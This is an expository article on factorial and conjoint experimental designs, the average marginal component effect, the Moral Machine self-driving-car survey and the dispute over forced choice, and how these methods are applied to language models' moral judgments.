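# Factorial and conjoint designs for measuring which features of a dilemma drive a moral verdict

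## How an experiment measures the weight of a feature in a moral verdict

Factorial and conjoint experiments are survey methods that measure which features of a described situation affect people's judgement of it, and by how much. The experimenter writes a situation with replaceable parts, varies each part independently, and compares the answers. Sociologists and market researchers developed these methods in the 1970s for surveys of people. Researchers now also use them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often with moral dilemmas such as whom a car with failed brakes should spare or whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five.

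### Why one dilemma is not enough

In the first of the two best-known trolley problems, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the second, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. But the stories differ in whether the death is the means of the rescue or a by-product, whether the bystander touches the victim, how close the two are, and whether the victim was on the tracks to begin with. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain why the verdicts differ. A larger sample would not show which, because everyone who reads the footbridge story reads all the differences at once.

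Statisticians call features that always move together "aliased". In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) give the example of an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration, which varied an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together in a news story. Readers may also have drawn conclusions about his education, language and religion, so the experiment could not isolate what they were reacting to. Better statistics have not removed the problem. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) begin with the same difficulty in learning preferences from large sets of choices. The options usually differ in many ways, and the choice alone does not show which difference led to it.

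The reason a language model gives for its verdict usually sounds sensible, but it may not be what drove the verdict. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, checked such reasons against behaviour. They gave language models pairs of options described by four attributes, each low, medium or high (for a drug, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), and had the model pick one option and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a regression to thousands of earlier choices and used it to estimate which attribute contributed most to the predicted choice in each new pair. The regression predicted about 80% of the new choices, but the attribute it identified matched the one the language model named only about 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the regression's errors rather than the language model's, as Freedman and Toni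 accept. Still, agreement is low enough that stated reasons should not be taken on trust, and checking them requires an estimate that comes from the verdicts alone.

### Ways of varying the features

A *scenario* is one complete dilemma presented to a person or a language model; survey researchers also call it a "vignette". A *feature* is a property of the scenario that the experimenter varies, such as the victims' age, and a *level* is one of its possible values, such as young or elderly. When the task is to choose between options, each option is a *profile*, described by its level on every feature. For example, a scenario in which a car must hit either an elderly man crossing on a green light or a young woman crossing on a red one has two profiles. The *verdict* is the answer the experimenter records, which can be a choice, a yes or no, or a rating.

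The most direct design changes one feature of a story at a time. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule (killing a gang leader to free his hostages, for instance) and wrote single-change variants of them. Some variants spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others turned strangers into the agent's family. Across 22 language models, most of the changes made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Each comparison is easy to interpret, but no variant combines vivid suffering with family, so the data cannot show whether family counts for more when the suffering is vivid.

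A *full factorial design* closes that gap by using every combination of levels. Two features with two levels each produce only four scenarios, but each added feature multiplies that number by its own number of levels. Hainmueller and colleagues ran an experiment on presidential candidates with six features of six levels and two features of two levels, which gives 186,624 different profiles.

A *fractional design* uses only a subset of the combinations, chosen so that the experimenter can still separate the effects of interest. This can greatly reduce the number of combinations to test, but some other effects become aliased again.

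In a *conjoint design*, the experimenter randomly draws the levels of several features for each profile and asks respondents to choose between profiles or rate them. In the candidate experiment, 311 people judged 3,466 profiles, less than 2% of those possible. Few profiles could have appeared more than once, so the data are nearly useless for estimating how people feel about any particular candidate. But each level of each six-level feature appeared in nearly 600 profiles, combined with varied levels of the other features, which is enough to estimate its average effect.

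Factorial surveys and conjoint analysis developed separately. The sociologist Peter Rossi devised the factorial survey, combining the control of a factorial experiment with the richness of a social survey. According to the abstract of a talk at NYU Shanghai, the idea goes back to comments by his dissertation adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, about showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, later built a general framework on Rossi's method. It covers beliefs about what is the case as well as judgements of what ought to be, and it estimates a separate equation for each respondent. Conjoint analysis came out of marketing, where Green and Rao introduced it in 1971 and where firms still use it to forecast demand and design products. Its mathematical basis goes back to work by Luce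 and Tukey in 1964. Hainmueller and colleagues added a causal interpretation, asking exactly which quantity a conjoint experiment estimates if the levels are random and the analyst assumes nothing about how respondents make up their minds. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, adopted their framework for an online survey about self-driving cars, and much of the work on language models builds on that study.

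### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter asks whether a harmful act is acceptable and varies two features. The act saves either one life or five. The harm is either a means, so that the rescue works only because the victim is harmed, or a side effect, so that the rescue would work just as well if the victim were somehow spared. Invented rates of approval for the four scenarios are:

| | Harm as means | Harm as side effect |
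|---|---|---|
| One life saved | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Five lives saved | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Saving five lives instead of one raises approval by 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 when the harm is a means, and by 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 when it is a side effect. The effect of lives saved is the average of the two, 0.30. Making the harm a side effect instead of a means raises approval by 0.20 when the act saves one life and by 0.60 when it saves five, for an average effect of 0.40.

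The *interaction* is how much one feature's effect changes with the level of the other. Here it is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Starting from the other feature gives the same number, 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, because both calculations add and subtract the same four cells. These respondents care a good deal about numbers only when nobody is being used.

An experimenter who changed one feature at a time from the top left cell would have found an effect of 0.10 for lives and 0.20 for side effect. Adding both to the starting value gives an expected approval of 0.40 for the bottom right cell, half the true figure. The experimenter could not have detected this error from the three scenarios tested.

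A fractional design fails differently. Add a third feature, the sex of the person who acts, and suppose it makes no difference whatever. There are now eight combinations, and a standard half fraction keeps these four:

| Lives saved | Role of the harm | Person acting | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Side effect | Woman | 0.80 |
| One | Means | Woman | 0.10 |
| Five | Means | Man | 0.20 |
| One | Side effect | Man | 0.30 |

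The average effects of lives saved and the role of the harm are still correct, at 0.30 and 0.40. But mean approval is 0.45 when a woman acts and 0.25 when a man does, so gender appears to have an effect of 0.20 when it has none. This happens because, in this subset, a woman acts exactly when the other two features are both high or both low, so comparing women with men also measures the interaction between those features. Fractional designs work well when interactions are small, but it seems rash to assume in advance that they are small for moral verdicts.

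### The average marginal component effect

The 0.30 and the 0.40 are instances of what Hainmueller and colleagues named the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. Write $\bar Y(\ell, a)$ for the probability that a profile wins the choice (or that an act wins approval) when the feature of interest has level $\ell$ and all the other features have the levels $a$. Write $p(a)$ for the share of scenarios in which the other features have those levels. The AMCE of moving the feature from a reference level $\ell_0$ to $\ell$ is then

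$$\text{AMCE}(\ell, \ell_0) = \sum_a \left[\, \bar Y(\ell, a) - \bar Y(\ell_0, a) \,\right] p(a).$$

The formula measures how much the probability of choosing a profile changes when one feature changes and everything else about the profile and whatever competes with it stays fixed. It averages this change over every possible setting of everything else, weighting each setting by how often it occurs. In the example, the only other thing that varies is the role of the harm. Each role has a share of one half, so the average is 0.10 × ½ + 0.50 × ½ = 0.30. Because $p(a)$ is part of the definition, the result depends on the experimenter's mix of scenarios as well as on the respondents.

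Awad and colleagues, for example, report an AMCE of 0.49 for age, meaning that a group of young characters was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than a group of elderly ones. The scenarios behind that figure set younger characters against older ones, so respondents spared the young in about three out of four cases.

The formula compares each profile with a twin that is identical except in one respect, and no respondent sees all those twins. Randomisation makes them unnecessary. Mean approval among all the five-life scenarios is a mixture of the means cell and the side-effect cell, and so is mean approval among the one-life scenarios. If the experimenter drew the role of the harm without regard to the number of lives, both mixtures have the same proportions, and subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of lives. In symbols, the observed mean at level $\ell$ is

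$$E[Y \mid \ell] = \sum_a \bar Y(\ell, a)\, p(a \mid \ell),$$

and independent randomisation means that $p(a \mid \ell) = p(a)$. The difference between the two observed means is then the AMCE. With half the scenarios of each kind, the means are 0.50 and 0.20, and their difference is 0.30.

Suppose instead that the dilemmas come from textbooks, and that the harm is a side effect in 80% of the five-life stories but a means in 80% of the one-life stories. Even though people judge each kind of dilemma as before, mean approval is now 0.68 for five lives and 0.14 for one. The difference of 0.54 is nearly twice the true average effect. The extra 0.24 comes from the role of the harm, which varies along with the number of lives.

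A linear regression does the same subtraction for all the features at once. Let $L$ be 1 when the act saves five lives and $S$ be 1 when the harm is a side effect, with 0 otherwise. Fitting approval to $L$ and $S$ over equal numbers of the four scenarios gives

$$\text{approval} = 0.00 + 0.30\,L + 0.40\,S.$$

The additive regression predicts 0.00, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.70, each off by 0.10, so it describes the verdicts poorly. But its estimates of the two average effects are exact. In this sense, the method doesn't need a theory of how respondents combine the features. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) states the general result that if the features vary independently, the regression coefficient equals the AMCE whether or not preferences are additive or linear.

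The meaning of a coefficient in a table of results depends on whether the model includes an interaction term. If the analyst adds one here, the equation becomes 0.10 + 0.10 $L$ + 0.20 $S$ + 0.40 $LS$ and fits all four cells perfectly. The coefficient on $L$ drops from 0.30 to 0.10 because it now measures the effect of lives only when the harm is a means. The average effect is this coefficient plus half the interaction, 0.10 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.30.

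### What has to hold

Hainmueller and colleagues prove that these simple estimators are unbiased under three assumptions. All of them are easier to grasp away from the survey.

The analysis assumes *no carryover between tasks*, meaning that respondents would give the same verdict on a scenario wherever it came in the sequence and whatever surrounded it. This may not hold if they judge later dilemmas against earlier ones. Researchers can partly test the assumption by estimating each effect separately for the first task, the second, and so on. In an experiment where Americans chose between would-be immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues found that needing an interpreter, rather than speaking fluent English, lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by between 13 and 19 percentage points across the five tasks, with no significant difference between tasks. If the effects had changed from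 task to task, the researchers could have analysed only each person's first task.

The assumption of *no profile-order effects* is that swapping two profiles on the page leaves the choice between them unchanged. It would fail if, for example, undecided respondents tended to pick whichever profile came first. Researchers can again check the assumption by splitting the data, this time by profile position. The interpreter penalty was 15 points for the profile in first position and 17 for the one in second. Awad and colleagues randomly switched the left and right positions of the two outcomes so that a habit of clicking on one side would not be correlated with any feature.

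The design assumes that the levels each respondent sees are drawn at random, independently of how that respondent would answer. Without randomisation, two features may tend to appear together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A grocer who stocks organic apples only in the large size, for example, cannot tell from his sales whether customers are paying for organic or for large. The design also assumes that every combination the effect averages over has some chance of appearing. The immigration experiment allowed no research scientists without a college education, so it cannot estimate the effect of a college education among research scientists. Ruling out combinations is called restricted randomisation, and the Moral Machine relied on it heavily.

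With language models, an experimenter can guarantee that nothing carries over between scenarios, as the first assumption requires, by presenting each one in a fresh session. The text of earlier scenarios is then absent from the model's input, which a reader can check in the code. Sauter and Schirmer isolated their sessions for this reason. With people, the assumption rests on a guess about memory, and the 132 people in their comparison survey had a weaker safeguard: each saw only one version of any given dilemma. Experimenters using language models still need to check for stability over time, since a company can replace the model behind a product name halfway through a study.

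In fresh sessions, a language model can judge both the one-life and five-life versions of a story without having seen the other. A person who has judged one version can no longer judge the other unprepared, so the theory for human respondents relies on averages over many people. A model's answers usually vary from one run to the next, so the experimenter asks repeatedly and estimates a probability for each version; Sauter and Schirmer took 60 answers per scenario. The difference between the two probabilities estimates the shift for each individual dilemma. This estimate averages over repeated answers from one model rather than over a population of respondents, so even a very precise estimate may hold only for that model.

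Starting a fresh session does not remove profile-order effects, because a model that tends to favour whichever option comes first will do so in every session. The remedy is to present each pair in both orders, as Freedman and Toni did, and average the results. The randomisation assumption means the same for language models as for people, because it concerns how the experimenter draws the profiles.

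### Three quantities that go by the name of weight

In this field, the "weight" of a feature can mean its average effect on verdicts, its coefficient in a choice model, or the importance that respondents say it has. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is a weight in the first sense. It measures how much a feature changes the probability of a verdict, averaged over a given mix of scenarios.

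A choice model explains each choice by a weighted sum of the features plus random error, and the weights are the coefficients of that sum. In the usual version, the logit, the coefficients are in log-odds, so the effect of a coefficient on a probability depends on the starting probability. A coefficient of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. The same coefficient can therefore produce a large average effect in a set of close calls and a tiny one in a set of easy cases. The feature with the largest coefficient is also not necessarily the one that decided a particular case. Freedman and Toni multiply each coefficient by the difference between the two options on that feature, so a feature on which the options are equal contributes nothing to the choice, however large its coefficient.

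Researchers measure stated importance by asking respondents how much each feature matters. Awad and colleagues added sliders for users to state their preferences on each of the survey's nine dimensions, in addition to making the choices used to estimate the AMCEs. Freedman and Toni asked for the single most important attribute and, in a separate session, for a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, compared stated and estimated weights directly, using non-moral decisions such as choosing flats and holidays. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each with its own random weights on five attributes. They then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices by logistic regression and asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They collected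 choices and reports in separate sessions so that a model could not infer its weights from its earlier answers, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) takes the same precaution. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for the larger model and 0.50 for the smaller, and it rose to about 0.75 for both after further training on examples of accurate reports. Correlations of this size show that the reports are informative about the choices, but a model could still be far off on the weight of any one feature.

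## The Moral Machine experiment of 2018 and the dispute over forced choice

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill after its brakes fail. Awad and colleagues opened it in June 2016, and their 2018 article reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors click on whichever of two outcomes they prefer. The car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The site has no button for a tie, so every answer is a forced choice.

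The researchers used these answers to estimate nine average effects, which others now use as a human benchmark. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their nine effects lie from the human ones. The meaning of these effects depends on which groups the website set against each other, which is easy to get wrong from the Moral Machine article alone because most of the details are in its supplementary information.

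### How the website builds a scenario

The site uses 20 characters: men and women, boys and girls, elderly people, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, large people, athletes, executives, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 scenarios. Twelve test six character dimensions, with two scenarios each for species, social status, gender, age, fitness and number of characters. The other is completely random, with any mixture of one to five characters on each side.

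To build a gender scenario, the program starts from seven matched pairs: woman and man, girl and boy, elderly woman and elderly man, and a female and male version of the large person, executive, athlete and doctor. It picks a group size from one to five and draws that many pairs, with repeats allowed. If it draws the girl and boy once and the doctors twice, one group is a girl and two female doctors, and the other is a boy and two male doctors. The groups match in size, age and profession, and differ only in gender.

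The program builds an age scenario in the same way, from six pairs: boy and man, man and elderly man, boy and elderly man, and the three female equivalents. The younger member of each pair joins one group and the older member joins the other. If the program draws boy and man, then man and elderly man, the younger group is a boy and a man and the older group is a man and an elderly man. An ordinary adult appears in four of the six pairs, so "young" in the published results means "younger than the other group".

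The program then sets three further features:

- *Intervention*: either group can be the one that dies if the car stays on course, which gives two possibilities.
- *Relation to the vehicle*: both groups are pedestrians, or the first group is in the car, or the second is, which gives three.
- *Legality*: there are no crossing signals, or a given group of pedestrians has a green light, or it has a red one, which again gives three. When both groups are pedestrians, the other group gets the opposite light.

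Each pair of groups therefore comes in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions. In one, the girl and the two female doctors cross on red straight ahead of the car, while the boy and the two male doctors cross on green in the other lane.

The number of distinct pairs of groups is a counting exercise. An age scenario has five places, and each holds one of the six pairs or stays empty. The order of the places doesn't matter, so there are $\binom{11}{5} = 462$ ways to fill them. Subtracting the one in which every place is empty leaves 461. Awad and colleagues give these totals:

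| Dimension | What faces what | Distinct pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against as many humans | 193,038 |
| Social status | Lower-status against as many higher-status characters | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older counterparts | 461 |
| Fitness | Less fit characters against fitter counterparts | 461 |
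| Number | A group against a copy of itself plus one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |

The six counts add up to 1,421,927, and multiplying by 18 gives 25,594,686, which the article rounds to "approximately 26 million". The set is much less varied than its size suggests, since more than 80% of the scenarios are about number and only 461 × 18 = 8,298 are about age, although each session contains two scenarios about number and two about age. A full factorial design would multiply the six counts, but here they are added because each scenario tests only one character dimension.

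### The restrictions and their repairs

Awad and colleagues excluded certain combinations so that the generator would not produce absurd scenarios. Some of these exclusions would distort a simple comparison of averages.

Passengers, for instance, have no legal status, because they are not crossing the road. A comparison of all pedestrians with all passengers would include pedestrians whom respondents spared less often because they were jaywalking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that respondents choosing between pedestrians and passengers spare the pedestrians 55% of the time when there are no signals, 65% when the pedestrians have a green light and 35% when they have a red one. With equal numbers of each kind of scenario, the pedestrians are spared 51.7% of the time, and being a pedestrian appears to have an effect of about 0.03. In the scenarios without signals, the effect is 0.55 − 0.45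 = 0.10. Awad and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of being a pedestrian only from scenarios that set pedestrians against passengers and have no signals. For the effect of legality, they use only scenarios with two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on green and the other on red.

The generator also leaves out the signals more often than it includes them, which matters if legality changes the effect of another feature. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the effect of age is 0.60 without signals, 0.50 when the younger group has the green light and 0.30 when it has the red one. If half the scenarios have no signals and a quarter have each signal, the unweighted average is 0.50. Awad and colleagues weight each observation by the inverse of the probability of its legality level, so that all three situations count equally and the average becomes 0.47.

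They weight the scenarios equally because the original frequencies do not reflect how often these situations occur in reality, but they give no evidence that equal frequencies do either. The weighting is useful because it makes the mix of scenarios explicit and even, but the result is still not an estimate for real roads.

The design also restricts which groups can face each other. One outcome is always to stay and the other always to swerve. Two groups of passengers never compete, since that would take a second car. In the twelve scenarios about character dimensions, the groups always differ on the dimension under test, so women face men, never other women. This is unavoidable for number. Awad and colleagues think it defensible for age, fitness and status if "young" means "younger" and so on. They concede that this justification doesn't extend to gender and species, since a car could be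 heading for one of two groups of men. The restriction does not bias the estimates, but it confines them to scenarios in which the groups differ on that dimension.

### The estimates

The researchers used linear regression to estimate each feature's average marginal component effect on the probability that respondents spare a group. For social status, they kept only the scenarios with homeless people and executives, but including the other scenarios gave a similar result.

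The largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Smaller effects followed for sparing the lawful, people of higher status, the fit, women and pedestrians. The preference for staying on course had the smallest effect, at 0.06, compared with 0.49 for age. One of the two groups always survives, so an effect of $d$ means that the favoured group is spared with probability $(1 + d)/2$, which is 74.5% for the younger group and 53% for the group spared by staying on course.

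The standard errors of these two estimates are 0.0008 and 0.0004, so sampling error is hardly a concern. The researchers split the data by position in the session and by side of the screen and found only small differences. Effects were larger among visitors who clicked for a written description of the scenario. This suggests that some visitors who didn't click failed to recognise the pictures, and that the published effects may be too small.

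A bigger worry is that the visitors selected themselves. About 70% were men, and most were college-educated people in their twenties and thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American respondents to match census data, only the preference for pedestrians changed much. As the researchers acknowledge, reweighting cannot correct for differences between the young men who visited the site and those who never did. Preferences also varied between countries, which the worldwide averages don't show. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a cluster of Latin American countries and some countries with French influence.

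Awad and colleagues called the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics. They also pointed out that one of them conflicts with rules a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which would prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. They said governments should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but did not claim that governments should give way to the public on this.

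### What the ranking compares

The order of the nine effects doesn't show that respondents put number ahead of age and age ahead of status, because the scenarios do not systematically trade the six character dimensions off against one another. For example, no age or number scenario makes respondents choose between one child and three elderly people. In the number scenarios, the larger group always contains a copy of the smaller one. Someone who would save one child over three elderly people can therefore still choose the larger group every time, and appear to have a strong preference for saving more people.

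Only one in thirteen scenarios is completely random and mixes the dimensions, and the researchers used these scenarios to estimate how much more or less likely each character, alone, was to be spared than an ordinary adult. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared, and a cat 16 points less. The remaining scenarios contain a few other differences, as when a homeless person faces a female executive, but these are incidental.

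Each character dimension competes with intervention, relation to the vehicle and legality, so the data can show directly how respondents choose when the younger group or the executives are jaywalking. A researcher could also try to compare two character dimensions indirectly through legality. If age outweighs legality and legality outweighs status, then age should outweigh status. This inference works if the features' effects add up, but some evidence suggests that they do not. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) describes two Moral Machine dilemmas that standard choice models treat as equivalent. Respondents treated them differently when the side with the children was crossing illegally.

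The ranking also depends on how large a difference the designers chose to show. The article gives separate effects for one, two, three and four extra characters, and the effect of two extra is about equal to the overall effect of number. A site that always showed one extra character, or always four, would have produced a different effect of number and perhaps a different ranking. The published ranking compares how lopsided the answers were in nine partly different sets of scenarios.

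### How adding matched pairs halves an effect

The supplementary information reports that, shortly before publication, the researchers added a small proportion of scenarios that set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that including these scenarios, weighted equally with the others, would have halved the effects of species, status, gender, age and fitness.

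The arithmetic for age is simple. In the published data, a younger group always faces an older one and survives with probability 0.745, while the older group survives with probability 0.255. Now let half the pairs match on age. When two young groups face each other, exactly one survives, so a young group's chance is 0.5 whatever the respondent thinks about age. The same goes for two elderly groups. The new averages are

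$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) = \tfrac12(0.745) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.6225,$$

$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}) = \tfrac12(0.255) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.3775.$$

The difference is 0.245, half of 0.49. In general, if a share $m$ of the pairs match, the effect is $(1 - m) \times 0.49$, so it shrinks as $m$ grows even if nobody's judgments change.

Awad and colleagues would also expect the effects of intervention, relation to the vehicle and legality to grow, because respondents choosing between identical groups have only these features to decide by. Suppose, for illustration, that these respondents let the car go straight on 60% of the time. The effect of inaction in those scenarios is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and averaging it equally with the published 0.06 gives 0.13. Age would then have less than twice the effect of inaction, compared with about eight times in the published estimates. The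 effect of number would stay the same, because the researchers added no matched scenarios for it.

The effect of age depends on the mix of pairs, so 0.49 and 0.245 are each correct for their own mix. Awad and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the first, because adding matched pairs for some features but not others would have made the nine effects harder to compare. But comparing effects across studies with different mixes can mislead. An ordinary conjoint experiment draws each profile's levels independently, so half the pairs match on a feature with two equally likely levels. A language model that chose exactly as the Moral Machine's visitors did would have an age effect of about 0.245 in such an experiment, and a researcher who compared this with the human 0.49 would wrongly conclude that the model gave age half as much weight.

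### Bigman and Gray's objection

Every number so far comes from people who had to choose between two outcomes. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this makes the Moral Machine almost unable to detect a preference for equality. Asking whether a car should kill men or women presupposes that it should take gender into account. Their example was race, which the site left out. If the site had made visitors choose between black and white people, the totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that anyone wanted racist cars on the road.

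For their first study, they recruited quasi-representative samples in the United States and Britain, and kept 2,352 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. They asked how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each of the Moral Machine's features except species. About half the participants (1,129), chosen at random, had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

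When respondents had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

Participants were randomly assigned to see the third option or not, so the answers changed because equal treatment was offered, not because of differences between samples or websites. How the study relates to the Moral Machine is less clear. Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the original ones, and the directions do agree. But their vote of 87.7% to 12.3% in favour of women is a difference of 0.75, far larger than the Moral Machine's effect for gender and even its stronger effect for age. This is probably because their question gave people nothing but gender to decide by, so those with a very slight preference for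 women gave the same answer as those with strong convictions. If so, the two percentages are compatible, because most people lean towards women if they have to pick, but almost nobody wants a car to act on that preference.

The third option, with the word "equally", might have attracted people simply because it was the only one that did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was therefore that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

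In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would decide using only structural features of the accident, such as the number of people and whether the car has to swerve. The other would also use personal features, such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second car combined all the personal features. Someone who wanted to protect children but was appalled by the idea of sparing the rich would have had to reject it.

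### The reply, and the sliders

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accepted that how people are asked affects their answers, but defended their method on three grounds.

They first pointed out that respondents could ignore any feature they thought irrelevant. Every scenario involves at least two features, so a person who objects to choosing by age can decide by another, for instance by always letting the car go straight on. The younger group is equally likely to be in the car's path or out of it, so the measured effect of age would have been zero if everyone had done this.

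This is correct, and it allows a rough test. If a share $q$ of respondents ignore age, the effect of age is at most $1 - q$, which it reaches when everyone else always saves the younger group. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. If 80% of the Moral Machine's visitors had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.20, but it was 0.49. Either the visitors were much less egalitarian than Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who endorse equality in principle still save the younger group when they must choose. Bigman and Gray were worried about the second possibility, and the fact that respondents could have ignored age does not rule it out.

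The objection about wording is stronger. In the first study, two options were worded in terms of killing and the third only in terms of equal treatment. Saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately and surely made it less popular. Awad and colleagues noted that the more neutral wording of the second study lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. (The printed version gives the fall as "by 16 percentage points to 27%", which appears to be an editing error.) So the 97.9% figure is partly a product of wording. But equal treatment of men and women still had 92.6% support after the change, so wording cannot be the main explanation there.

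Their third argument rested on the nine sliders for stating preferences, which they had not analysed in the 2018 article. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant treating them equally, without any words to make that position attractive. The reply reports the sliders of 585,531 users:

| Features | Effect in the scenarios | Most common slider position |
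|---|---|---|
| Species, number, age, legality | Strong | Away from equality |
| Intervention, relation to the vehicle, fitness, gender | Weak | Equality |
| Social status | Clear preference for higher status | Equality |

Awad and colleagues concluded that forced choices and slider responses differed clearly only on social status. They accepted that, on status, the scenarios had probably revealed an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

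The sliders are less independent of the choices than this suggests, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the scenarios they had just judged. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, moved at least one particular slider of the nine. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for each slider using only the users who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This check helps, but people who move a slider may still stay close to where it started, and may want to look consistent with their earlier choices.

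More importantly, the table supports much of Bigman and Gray's case. Awad and colleagues count gender and fitness as agreements because both methods show weak preferences. But Bigman and Gray claimed that most people want cars to disregard these features, and equality was the most common slider position for both. The slider results also support them on social status, making three of the five personal features tested. The remaining disagreement is about age and obeying the law, and on the law Bigman and Gray's own second study found a narrow majority against equal treatment.

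### Age after the exchange

The dispute therefore matters most for age, the one strong preference that the German rules would prohibit a car from acting on. Bigman returned to the question in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). The three argue that "treat equally" does not tell the car what to do, because someone will die and a rule against considering age only excludes one way of deciding who. They therefore replaced the vague third option with rules that a car could follow: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next.

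Each of 102 participants judged three dilemmas (a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, a child or an elderly person) with each of the three rules as the third option. They chose the impartial rule 76.1% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67.0% when it was random choice and 61.1% when it was alternation. The differences between the dilemmas were larger. For status, 73.5% of answers were impartial. For gender and age, the results can be set beside the earlier ones, using the figures for age that Paulo and colleagues give from Bigman and Gray's studies:

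| Third option | Impartial on gender | Impartial on age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (2020, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (2020, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (2025) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Impartiality between men and women persists under every wording. Impartiality about age falls by almost half as the option states more explicitly what the car will do, and in the last study most answers favoured saving the child. Paulo and colleagues warn that the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, and their sample is small. Still, the 2025 figure removes the apparent contradiction with the Moral Machine. If 41.2% of respondents ignored age, its effect could be as high as 0.588, which is above the Moral Machine's estimate of 0.49.

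It also matters whether people are setting a policy or judging a particular crash. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey that added a "no preference" answer to scenarios like the Moral Machine's. Participants chose it in nearly one in five scenarios, far below the support for equal treatment in most of Bigman and Gray's questions. The two answers aren't equivalent, since "no preference" may mean indifference rather than a belief in equality. But the low figure suggests that people who see two particular groups, including their sizes and traffic signals, usually find some reason to choose between them. A general question about men and women, or children and the elderly, gives them only one feature on which to base a choice.

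## Moral Machine dilemmas put to language models

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) turned the Moral Machine's pictures into text so that language models could judge the same kinds of dilemma as the website's visitors. The study covered four models from 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. Later work, however, reuses its scenarios, its prompt and its method of comparing models with people.

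### From pictures to "Case 1" and "Case 2"

Takemoto wrote a program that generated 50,000 scenarios following the Moral Machine's published rules. Each scenario consists of two short descriptions, both of which list who dies and who survives. In the article's example, the car in Case 1 goes straight and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red. In Case 2 it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

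The text is more explicit than the pictures. It states that the pedestrians "were flouting the law by crossing on the red signal", whereas website visitors had to notice the signal in the drawing. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who opened the written description, so part of any gap between models and people may come from the difference in format.

Takemoto asked the model which case was "better for autonomous driving" and told it to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", then discarded every answer that did not clearly pick one. Each case describes a crash, so a model that picks Case 1 in the example chooses to kill the pedestrians and spare the passengers.

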